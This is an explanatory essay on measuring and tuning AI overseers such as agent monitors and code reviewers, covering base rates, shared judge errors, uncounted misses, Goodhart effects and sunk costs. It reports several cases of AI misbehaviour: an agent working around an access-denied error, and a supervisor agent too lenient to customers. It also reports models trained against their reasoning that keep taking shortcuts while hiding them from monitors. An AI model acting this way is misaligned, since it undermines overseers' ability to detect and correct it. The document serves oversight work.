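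Careful experts can also disagree, because a rule is vague or because they differ on how serious a fault must be to count. Even well-resourced companies have trouble with their labels. Trębacz and colleagues mention that using the reviewer inside OpenAI exposed inconsistencies in datasets the company had trusted.

To test for this, an operator can have two or more experts label the same sessions independently, without seeing the overseer's verdicts. The sample should include many flagged and borderline sessions. In a purely random sample, two experts who carelessly labeled every session innocent would agree perfectly, and nobody would notice their carelessness. If the experts disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the overseer, no prompt can do measurably better on those labels. Someone first has to settle what the rule means, as curl's maintainers did when they listed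 the kinds of fault they don't count as vulnerabilities.

### A changed environment

An overseer may get worse because the agents have new tools or a new model, or because the company has changed its rules. Its precision can also fall because the agents are behaving better. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent that tried a series of ways around an "Access is denied" error. OpenAI concluded that the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged this and revised them, after which such incidents became less frequent. A change like that lowers the base rate of violations. If the violations in the running example fell from 10 a week to 5, precision would fall from 8% to about 4%, even though the monitor had not changed.

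The operator can diagnose the problem with two comparisons. The first is to rerun the overseer on old labelled cases. If it does worse than it once did, the overseer has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the underlying model. The second is to run it on a fresh labelled sample and check recall and the false positive rate, which, unlike precision, don't depend on the base rate. If both have held steady, violations have become rarer, and rewriting the prompt would not fix anything. If they are worse on new cases but unchanged on old ones, the new cases include kinds that the old ones didn't.

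A better prompt is more likely to help when the overseer has lost accuracy because the agents changed than when it is missing information. Adding a paragraph about the agents' new tools, for example, may restore much of the lost accuracy. But the operator needs a new set of labels to confirm that each fix worked. If the agents change every month, the operator has to count this as part of the regular work of running the overseer.

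### Errors shared with the system it watches

An overseer may overlook an agent's mistake because it would have made the same mistake itself. The risk is most obvious when both run on the same model, but using different models doesn't remove it.

Measuring shared errors takes some care, because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and err independently, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. A measure called error consistency removes this expected overlap:

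k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results actually matched on 91% of questions, k would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A k of 0 means that the models err independently, and a k of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refines the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice.

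They then had nine models mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, since more accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, against 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

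Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Buying the overseer from another supplier may therefore help less than an operator hopes. But these results are correlations, and they come from exam questions and from models much weaker than those of late 2026. Shared errors might matter more or less when the task is reading the record of an agent's work.

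Project Vend had a supervisor of this sort. To stop Claudius giving so much away, Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, which had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the supervisor approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected, and another employee had to tell them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

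Anthropic attributes the shared blind spots to both agents running on the same underlying model, and suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of the supervisor. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would have required a supervisor built on a different model. Anthropic also attributes many of the agents' problems to their training to be helpful, and another company's helpful model might have been just as lenient. The approval rate isn't an error rate either, because some of those customers may have deserved a refund. Firmer prompting did fix one of the supervisor's faults, its habit of spending whole nights exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". Anyone who read the messages could see that fault, but an instruction against a blind spot nobody has identified is harder to write. A general instruction to be more suspicious would mostly lower the supervisor's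 threshold for objecting.

An operator can look for errors that the overseer shares with the agent by comparing the share of mistakes it catches in work by the agent's own model, an unrelated model, and people. The mistakes should be about equally difficult to spot, which is hard to arrange. OpenAI has made part of this comparison, using a reviewer and a code-writing agent built on the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a consistently higher share of known bugs in human-written code than in the agent's code. Its recall on the agent's code also fell faster when they cut its reasoning budget. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would the agent's bugs being harder to spot, and OpenAI suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in difficulty. Running another developer's reviewer on the same bugs would help distinguish these explanations.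 If it did equally well on both kinds of code, shared errors would be the likelier explanation, and the operator could try changing the overseer's model or adding a second overseer.

### Misses that nobody has counted

These tests all need cases that the overseer got wrong. False alarms are easy to collect because the overseer reports them, but somebody has to search for the misses.

OpenAI's internal agent monitor shows how hard it is to measure how often an overseer misses problems. By March 2026 it had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions, Tarre reports. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them prompted by staff deliberately testing it, and none of the highest severity in real conversations. It caught everything that employees had reported separately, as well as incidents they hadn't reported. It also had a perfect score on a test in which an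 agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI described the test as easier in several respects than real use. Yet the company said it could not confidently measure the monitor's miss rate in open-ended real traffic.

In the running example, the monitor leaves 9,891 sessions unreported each week. Suppose staff read 1,000 of them at random, which takes 333 hours at 20 minutes each, and find no violations. At 95% confidence, the unread sessions could still contain as many as 28 violations, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from about 24% to 100%.

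Comparing the monitor with employees' reports takes much less work, but employees tend to notice the obvious cases, which a monitor is also likely to catch. If they report five out of ten violations and the monitor caught all five, its record on the other five is still unknown. The recall figures for OpenAI's code reviewer have the same limitation, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, because the test contained only bugs that people had already identified. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another source of cases, in which reasoning models study how users respond to an AI system to find misbehaviour that earlier testing did not anticipate. This method can find a problem only when the user's response shows some sign of it.

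By October OpenAI was using several layers of monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, as well as a human response. If layers work as successive filters, their misses add up, so three layers that each pass on 95% of the real violations they receive would deliver only about 86% to a person. An operator therefore needs to measure how many violations reach a person, as well as how many the first layer flags.

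OpenAI evaluates this system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past the defences. Recorded incidents include only those that somebody caught. Simulated attacks give a miss rate, but only for attacks that someone thought of. Red-teaming can show that there is a way past the monitor, but not how often agents would take it. Audits examine real traffic, but they need enormous samples if violations are rare.

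An operator can make an audit more efficient by temporarily lowering the monitor's threshold in shadow mode and checking the additional sessions it flags. On the bell-curve assumption, allowing 500 false alarms a week instead of 100 would uncover about three-quarters of the violations the monitor now misses, but would require reading about 400 more sessions. Reading 400 unreported sessions at random would uncover about 4% of those violations. Lowering the threshold only helps find violations that scored just below the usual threshold. It would still miss any that the monitor scored as perfectly innocent, perhaps because the agent hid them well or the two models share a blind spot.

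Without an estimate of recall, an operator can't tell whether a new prompt has improved the monitor or only made it flag less. If weekly false alarms fall from 100 to 50 and correct findings fall from 9 to 8, the new prompt may have missed a violation that the old one would have caught, or the drop in correct findings may be due to chance or to fewer violations that week.

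## How repeated tuning makes an overseer look better than it is

An operator who rewrites an overseer's prompt many times usually scores each version on the same labelled cases and keeps the best one. The winning score is nearly always too high, because that version won partly by luck. With enough attempts, the best score can keep rising while the overseer gets no better at its job.

### Goodhart's law

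This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point about British monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, all of which can affect an overseer.

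- Regressional Goodhart comes from choosing by an imperfect measure. Any such measure is the true quality plus some error, so an operator who picks the prompt with the highest score also tends to pick one with a lucky error. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern that held in the usual range fails outside it. Suppose that, among versions of an agent monitor that make 50 to 150 reports a week, staff find the quieter ones more useful. An operator who then tunes for the fewest possible reports will end up with a monitor that reports almost nothing.
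- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure and so breaks its link with the goal. Suppose a monitor's findings are more often correct when they quote a log entry, because clear violations leave something to quote. If the operator orders the monitor to put a quotation in every finding, the findings become easier to check, but they may be wrong just as often. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example, in which good answers tend to be long because they are informative, but picking answers for their length doesn't make them better.
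- Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with goals of their own. If an operator pays a supplier according to how many of its code reviewer's comments developers accept, the supplier has a reason to tune the reviewer towards comments that are easy to accept.

The severity of the regressional effect depends on how large the errors get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a bell curve, prompts with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than they appear. But if very large errors are common enough, the relationship can reverse among the top scorers, so that a higher score indicates a worse prompt. Such an error might arise when a prompt contains the answers to some of the test cases.

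### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose an operator writes 20 prompts, each of which would judge 80% of cases correctly in the long run, and scores them all on the same 100 labelled cases. Each score varies by chance, with a standard error of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The standard error is 4 percentage points, so scores of 76% or 84% would be common. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt should score about 80 + 1.87 × 4, or 87.5%. The operator would appear to have eliminated more than a third of the overseer's errors, but on new cases that prompt would be right 80% of the time, like the other 19.

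In practice the scores aren't independent. The prompts run on the same model and are tested on the same cases, so a case that is easy for one is usually easy for the others, and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Luck that all the prompts share doesn't raise one score above the rest, so if every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the top-scoring prompt's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − r). The table shows the expected score of the top-scoring prompt on 100 cases when every prompt is truly 80% accurate.

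| Prompts tried | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.7% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 85.3% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Prompts that differ by only a sentence or two probably have highly correlated scores, which limits the inflation to two or three points. But such small edits are also likely to produce only small real gains, so luck can still account for most of the apparent improvement. Using four times as many cases halves the inflation, while trying more candidates increases it. Google Flu Trends, a flu-tracking service, had this second problem because it chose its search terms from about 50 million.

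Recall is especially easy to inflate when violations are rare. Suppose 20 prompts would each catch 90% of violations in the long run, and the operator tests them on a week with 10 known violations. Each prompt has a 35% chance of catching all 10, so on average seven of the 20 will appear to have perfect recall. Correlation between the prompts' results doesn't change that average.

### How a held-out set wears out

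The usual protection is a held-out set of labelled cases, which the operator uses only to measure the result of tuning. If the operator scores the winning prompt once on 100 held-out cases, it should get about 80%, the true figure. But an operator who expected 87.5% will probably revise the prompt and score it on the same cases again. After several rounds, those cases have helped to choose the prompt, so they no longer provide an independent test, even if nobody has copied anything from them into the prompt.

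*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why repeated tuning is harder to correct for than a comparison of 20 prompts. An operator who lists every prompt in advance can allow for the number of attempts by demanding stronger evidence from each. But if each new prompt depends on earlier scores, there is no fixed list to correct for.

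As an extreme example, suppose someone writes 100 rules that each decide by coin toss whether a session contains a violation, and scores them on 100 held-out cases. The best single rule will score about 62.5% by luck. But if the person keeps each rule that scored above 50%, reverses each rule that scored below 50%, and lets them all vote, the combined vote will be right on about 79% of the held-out cases. On new cases, it will still be right only half the time. An engineer who keeps a prompt instruction when it raises the held-out score and removes it when it lowers the score does something similar on a smaller scale.

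Dwork and colleagues also mention people who use a held-out set to decide when to stop. Suppose an operator plans to keep tuning until the overseer scores 88% on 100 cases. A prompt that is truly 80% accurate has only a 2.5% chance of reaching that score, but if the operator tries 20 such prompts and their scores are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach it. A stop rule (a condition fixed in advance for ending the work) should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as set a target score.

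Their remedy is a "reusable holdout". The person tuning the prompt never sees the held-out cases and can consult them only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a prompt's score on the tuning cases with its score on the held-out cases. If the two scores are close, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing else. If they are far apart, the prompt has overfitted (fitted the quirks of the tuning cases), and the algorithm returns the held-out score with random noise added. Because each answer reveals so little, the person tuning can ask many questions before the held-out scores become unreliable. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted prompts grows no faster than the square of that size.

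An operator with only 100 labelled cases probably can't get much from the formal guarantee, but it can apply the same principle. Someone other than the prompt's author can keep the held-out cases, report only whether the gain holds up, and replace the cases after a few reports.

### Tuned prompts on new cases

Recent experiments show that the gap between tuning scores and later performance can be large. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models on tests of law, general knowledge, mathematics, privacy and instruction-following. Across the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation cases, which had helped guide the rewriting, but by 5.2 points on unseen cases, about a third less. In three of the 12 runs where the validation score rose, accuracy on the unseen cases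 fell slightly.

One of those three runs involved a task much like an overseer's, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under American law. The new prompt gained 12 points on 25 validation cases but lost 2 points on 49 unseen ones, where it corrected 8 errors and introduced 9 new ones. Mitra and Mahmud also found that accuracy was 95.3% when the test cases leaked into the feedback and 73.4% when they did not.

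Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tuned a panel of three AI judges that decides whether the evidence supplied with a claim supports it. An overseer does similar work when it compares an agent's summary with the log. The original panel judged 15 of the 24 tuning cases correctly. Two of the tuned versions got 16 right, so the tuning cases did not show which of the two was better. On 120 new cases, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, while the original scored 53.3%.

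Ji tested seven versions. Taken alone, the winner's result had a 1.6% probability of arising by luck, but correcting for seven attempts raises that to about 11%. The winner also gained 5 points on a second set of 120 cases, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, the improvement consisted entirely of a change in threshold. In all seven cases that the winner corrected in the first comparison, the original panel had declined to give a verdict, which counted as an error, and the new version gave one. Another 49 of the 120 cases stayed wrong under every prompt.

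Tuning can also leave a system much worse than before. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that an automatic optimiser had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on a 50-question test, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. That drop is extreme, but *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which derives mathematical guarantees for prompts tuned on few examples, describes overfitting as prevalent when data are scarce.

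A fresh sample from the same source doesn't always reveal the problem either. *TextReg* (2026) describes tuned prompts that still do well on held-out cases of the familiar kind but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks. These prompts often grow as they accumulate narrow instructions that fit particular examples. For example, an agent monitor's prompt might include "Do not flag the nightly backup script", which removes a false alarm but also makes the monitor ignore the script if an agent later misuses it.

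### Better scores without better oversight

Even a gain that holds up on new cases may not improve oversight, because the operator may have chosen a poor target. An overseer can do better on common targets such as precision, approval, fewer complaints or agreement with past labels without finding more problems.

An overseer can raise its precision by setting its threshold so strict that it rarely reports anything. If the agent monitor reported only the three most blatant violations each week, its precision would be 100%, but it would miss the other seven.

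An overseer can raise its approval rate by reporting trivia. Suppose a code reviewer makes 50 comments a week and developers accept half of them. If it adds 50 remarks about spelling and developers accept 90% of those, its approval rate rises to 70%, though it finds no more bugs. Based on the time given earlier for a remark about style, and assuming that the accepted remarks are the correct ones, the added remarks waste about three hours a week.

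Complaints fall when an overseer flags only obvious violations, because it raises fewer false alarms and nobody complains about missed violations they don't know about. Staff or ordinary software would probably have noticed many of the obvious ones anyway. Complaints also fall when people stop reading the findings, so an operator should check whether anyone still opens them.

An overseer agrees more with past labels when it copies the labellers' mistakes, as in the earlier example of the mislabelled sessions. Labels from daily work are especially risky. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* discusses alerts about passwords and access keys accidentally left in code. A developer may close a correct alert because they have already replaced the key, they accept the risk, or the alert is holding up their work. An overseer tuned to predict which alerts developers close would learn to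 suppress some correct alerts.

To guard against this, an operator can pair each target with a limit on the harm that pursuing it might do. For example, the operator can try to raise precision without letting recall on planted violations fall below a fixed level.

### Offline results and daily use

GitHub followed this approach when it developed a language-model system to reduce false alarms from its secret scanner. Suppressing an alert about a real key can do more harm than sending an unnecessary one, so the team decided in advance how much recall it was willing to lose. It rejected any version that lost more than that, however much precision improved. It also repeated the evaluation after every meaningful change, and changed one major thing at a time so that it could tell what had caused any difference.

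The resulting system removed 95% of the false alarms in an offline dataset, where the team could test it without affecting developers, and kept recall within the limit. GitHub gives no corresponding figure for daily use by real developers. It treats the offline result as a reason to begin an online experiment and warns that offline gains may not carry over.

Improvements in testing may not carry over to real cases, partly because test cases are often tidier. One team found that a model checking text for secrets could assess the wrong piece of text because a nearby variable had a name that sounded more like a secret. A dataset with only one possible secret per example would never reveal this fault. Real cases may also have missing or truncated context.

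A small difference in the mix of cases can have a large effect. Suppose a filter removes 95% of false alarms in testing, but in daily use a fifth of false alarms are of an ambiguous kind that the test left out, and the filter removes only half of those. The overall reduction falls to 86%, so 14% of false alarms reach developers, almost three times the 5% that got through in testing.

Repeating an offline evaluation after every change is a good way to catch changes that break something, but it also lets the same cases influence many decisions. GitHub doesn't describe a separate set of cases for a final measurement, so some of the 95% may be due to luck from repeatedly choosing changes that scored well on them. The online experiment would guard against that too, as long as the team didn't rely on developers' dismissals to count false alarms.

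### When the overseen system adapts

An overseer can also lose its value without any change to its prompt, because the system it watches adapts to it. This is most likely when an AI developer uses the overseer's findings in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. If each finding lowers the reward, training favours behaviour that leads to fewer findings. The model may misbehave less, or, even without intending to deceive anyone, it may misbehave in ways the overseer doesn't report. The overseer's own figures look the same in both cases.

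Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses an existing training run that acted directly on a model's reasoning. Terms related to taking shortcuts, meaning earning the reward without properly doing the task, became 61% less frequent. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

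Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. An overseer that only read the reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts by the end, while its count of suspicious remarks suggested a great improvement.

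The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run, though it is only one comparison.

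Researchers had already produced this effect deliberately. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a model at OpenAI with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for several such incidents. It argues that they give a misleading picture of how well current models behave, and that future models could partly inherit the problem if they learn from the affected reasoning. It adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the ability to monitor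 the reasoning.

Rewriting the overseer's prompt can't restore information that the agent's reasoning no longer contains. The operator can look at other evidence, such as the agent's actions and their results, but may have to retire an overseer that depends on the reasoning alone. To notice the problem in time, the operator needs a second check that has no influence on training. If the overseer's findings fall by half but the second check still finds as many problems as before, the overseer has probably become less sensitive.

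A milder version can occur without training. An operator who keeps rewriting an agent's instructions until the monitor stops raising alerts is also selecting for instructions that don't trigger alerts, though a few rewrites select much less strongly than a long training run. Fixing the causes of particular violations is still worthwhile, but the operator should confirm that the fixes worked using something other than the monitor's alerts.

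### When tuning works

Tuning can still produce real gains. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), researchers used only 24 validation tasks to tune the prompt of an agent that looks up information and writes reports. On 500 test tasks whose topics had played no part in the tuning, the agent's average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than the one on the validation tasks, but with 500 test tasks it is very unlikely to be luck.

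Some of the prompts that Mitra and Mahmud tested did better on unseen cases than on validation cases. One prompt, for removing private information from requests, gained 23 points in validation and 26 on the unseen cases, where it corrected 10 failures and introduced none. The original prompt had succeeded on fewer than half of the unseen cases, so there was plenty to fix, and the optimiser had made at most three attempts. These experiments used research agents and small models on ordinary tasks, so an operator shouldn't expect gains of the same size from an agent monitor.

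Selection also works better with more test cases. In the earlier calculation, all 20 prompts were equally good, so the winner's whole advantage was luck. Suppose instead that their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that their luck is independent. On 100 cases, the winner will appear to beat the average by about 8.3 points, of which only 1.7 are real. On 1,600 cases, it will appear to beat the average by 4.2 points, of which 3.3 are real. The larger test gives the winner a lower score but more often picks a prompt that really is good, so the resulting overseer is better.

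### Signs of a real improvement

An operator can look for several signs that a gain is real.

- The gain appears on cases that the operator collected after it had finished the prompt, the first time it looks.
- The gain is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Ji's original panel varied by about 3.3 points when nothing had changed.
- The new prompt corrects many more cases than it breaks. If it made no real difference, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way. One of Mitra and Mahmud's prompts corrected 12 unseen cases and broke 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Another corrected 7 and broke 6, which means very little.
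- False alarms fall while recall on known and planted violations stays the same.
- The improvement extends to kinds of cases that nobody had in mind when writing the prompt.
- The prompt hasn't become a list of exceptions. In the research-agent experiment, the last two candidates were longer than the earlier ones and did worse in validation.
- The operator knows how many versions it tried, including those it abandoned, and has allowed for that number.
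- Problems that people discover by other means, such as customer complaints or audits, also become less common among the cases the overseer had passed.

Confirming a small gain takes many labels. Suppose a new prompt is truly 4 points more accurate than the old one and changes the verdict on 15% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 730 fresh labelled cases. At 20 minutes each, labelling them takes more than 240 hours, and the cases start to become less reliable as a test once the operator uses them to choose another prompt. If the new prompt is 20 points better and changes 30% of verdicts, about 56 cases are enough. An operator that can't get hundreds of new labels for each revision should stop making small edits to the prompt and try changes that could make a large difference, such as using a stronger model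 or giving the overseer access to missing information.

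## Sunk costs and the failure to stop

An operator who has spent months on an overseer may keep tuning it for that reason, even when recent results give little reason to expect improvement. A sunk cost is money or effort that has already been spent and can't be recovered. The salaries of the engineers who built an agent monitor are an example, since the company has paid them whether or not it keeps the monitor. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it.

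Continuing after a failure isn't always escalation. Suppose two companies each pay for a seventh attempt to fix a monitor's prompt. One continues because the sixth attempt revealed that the monitor was reading truncated logs, which the engineers can now correct. The other doesn't want to admit that it wasted the first six attempts. Only the second is escalating, though both may say they are close to a solution. A useful test is whether the operator would pay for the next attempt if it had received the overseer for free, along with the full record of its results.

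### Experiments on people

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned buyers of season tickets for a university theatre to one of three prices. Some paid the full $15, and others received a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. All of them could attend at no further cost, so the price should have made no difference. But each group had fewer than 20 people, the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and it disappeared over the last five plays.

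Their questionnaires gave a much larger effect. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing the plane. In another version, the company had spent nothing, and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

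The students who refused may have thought that a $1 million plane would be inferior, so Arkes and Blumer raised the price to $10 million for another group. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. But that group would have had to spend about ten times as much as the students who were finishing a plane, so neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the sunk cost.

Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already invested gave an average of 41%, and those who had not gave 34%. People who keep a failing project going may therefore sincerely believe it has good prospects.

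Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, tested whether being responsible for a decision affects how much people later invest in it. Business students played a financial executive. Some chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million, while others were told that someone else had already chosen. Both groups then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the original division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

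Later attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's task to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more than in the original study. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first decision. The replication omitted a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice, which might have strengthened their commitment. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

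The evidence on sunk costs in general is also uneven. Białek and colleagues cite one successful replication and an experiment in which the same people showed a sunk cost effect in imaginary scenarios but the reverse when they made actual choices. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three earlier studies of people's reluctance to waste things, and two replicated. So people do sometimes escalate, but an operator shouldn't assume that anyone who wants another round of tuning is doing so.

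Studies of software projects come closer to the decision about an overseer. *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on surveys, case studies and published accounts by Mark Keil and others of troubled IT projects, including Denver International Airport's automated baggage system. These projects involved real money and careers. But researchers can't rerun a project without its past spending to see whether managers would have stopped sooner. And cases chosen because managers kept investing in a failing project don't show how common that is.

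### Why prompt tuning may be prone to escalation

None of these studies involved an AI overseer, so the case that prompt tuning encourages escalation is mostly an argument by analogy.

Each attempt to improve an overseer costs little, so a company that would hold a formal review before spending $200,000 might approve ten rounds at $20,000 each without one. A prompt can also seem nearly finished for months, because the next change is only a sentence or two. The airline students were in a similar position, since 90% of the work appeared to be done.

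Successes are also easier to see than failures. If a monitor once stopped an agent from deleting a customer database, its team will remember that, but nobody sees most of the violations it misses. Repeated tuning can also inflate the monitor's scores and make another round look worthwhile.

The person who built the overseer often judges its results, and experiments suggest that being responsible for a decision can bias that judgment. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) compared people who had made a failing investment with people who had inherited it. Across three experiments, those responsible did not look for more favourable information. But in the two experiments that examined how people judged the information, those responsible gave more weight to points in favour of reinvesting, which partly explained why they invested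 more. By analogy, an engineer might collect every false alarm and then explain most of them away as unusual cases.

Finally, another model is always on the way. An operator can attribute each failure to the current model and wait for the next one, which may be better. No failure then counts as a reason to stop.

Some of this also supports continuing to try. If each attempt takes little money or effort and the reward is large, making many attempts is sensible, and switching to a new model has fixed some overseers that better prompts could not. The risk is that the operator never adds up the attempts or considers what they have revealed.

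### Do language models escalate?

An operator may use an AI agent to tune the overseer, or ask a model whether to keep improving it. Letting a model decide would help if models ignored sunk costs, but the evidence on whether they do varies greatly with the setting.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini. When a division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if the model had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if it had inherited the choice. Staw found the opposite in people. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, under 12 conditions. The sunk cost effect was zero in nine of them and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models recommended continuing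 failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

Barkett and colleagues did see escalation when they changed the situation. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports that one division received an average of 46% of the money in one group and 99% in another. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average cannot be 49%, as the paper states. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money. But the executive also held stock options tied to the division, so the model may have been responding to the character's financial interests rather than to past spending.

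*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) describes an experiment more relevant to tuning. Xiao and Yu gave AI agents research questions along with a record of ten earlier steps. In some trials those steps followed a trail that led nowhere, and in others they were equally long but unrelated to any possible answer. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the unrelated steps. For seven of them the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of trials after the unrelated steps but in only 23.5% after the dead end.

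The agents showed no detectable difference in behavior whether the prompt described the earlier work as their own or somebody else's. They may therefore have been following the topics already in their context rather than worrying about wasted effort. The practical risk is similar either way, since an agent that reads twenty failed versions of a prompt may write another much like them. An operator could instead start a new agent and give it the overseer's errors and a short list of what has failed.

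*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that should have ended the run, but no agent acted on it. The analysis does not show that past effort was the cause.

### A stopping calculation

Past attempts should affect the decision as evidence about whether the next one will work. Suppose each round of tuning costs $20,000, an overseer that reaches its target would be worth $150,000, and every round has the same unknown chance of success.

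Before the first round, the operator considers every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. Each failure makes high chances of success less plausible, because an overseer that was easy to fix would probably have been fixed by now. If the chance of success is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging p over the uniform prior, with each value weighted by that probability, gives the chance that the next round succeeds:

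chance of success after n failures = 1 / (n + 2)

The expected net gain from another round is therefore:

$150,000 / (n + 2) − $20,000

| Failures so far | Spent so far | Chance that the next round succeeds | Expected net gain from the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 50% | +$55,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | 33% | +$30,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | 25% | +$17,500 |
| 3 | $60,000 | 20% | +$10,000 |
| 4 | $80,000 | 17% | +$5,000 |
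| 5 | $100,000 | 14% | +$1,429 |
| 6 | $120,000 | 12.5% | −$1,250 |

The best choice is to continue after five failures and stop after six. Planning several rounds ahead doesn't change this, because each further failure makes the next round less attractive.

The calculation doesn't use the second column. The operator should stop after six failed rounds even if a supplier had paid for all of them. If the operator had instead spent $120,000 on a single failed round and further rounds would cost $20,000, it should continue, because one failure leaves a 33% chance of success. After six failures, there is only a one in eight chance that the next round would succeed and leave the project $10,000 ahead overall, with $150,000 gained and $140,000 spent.

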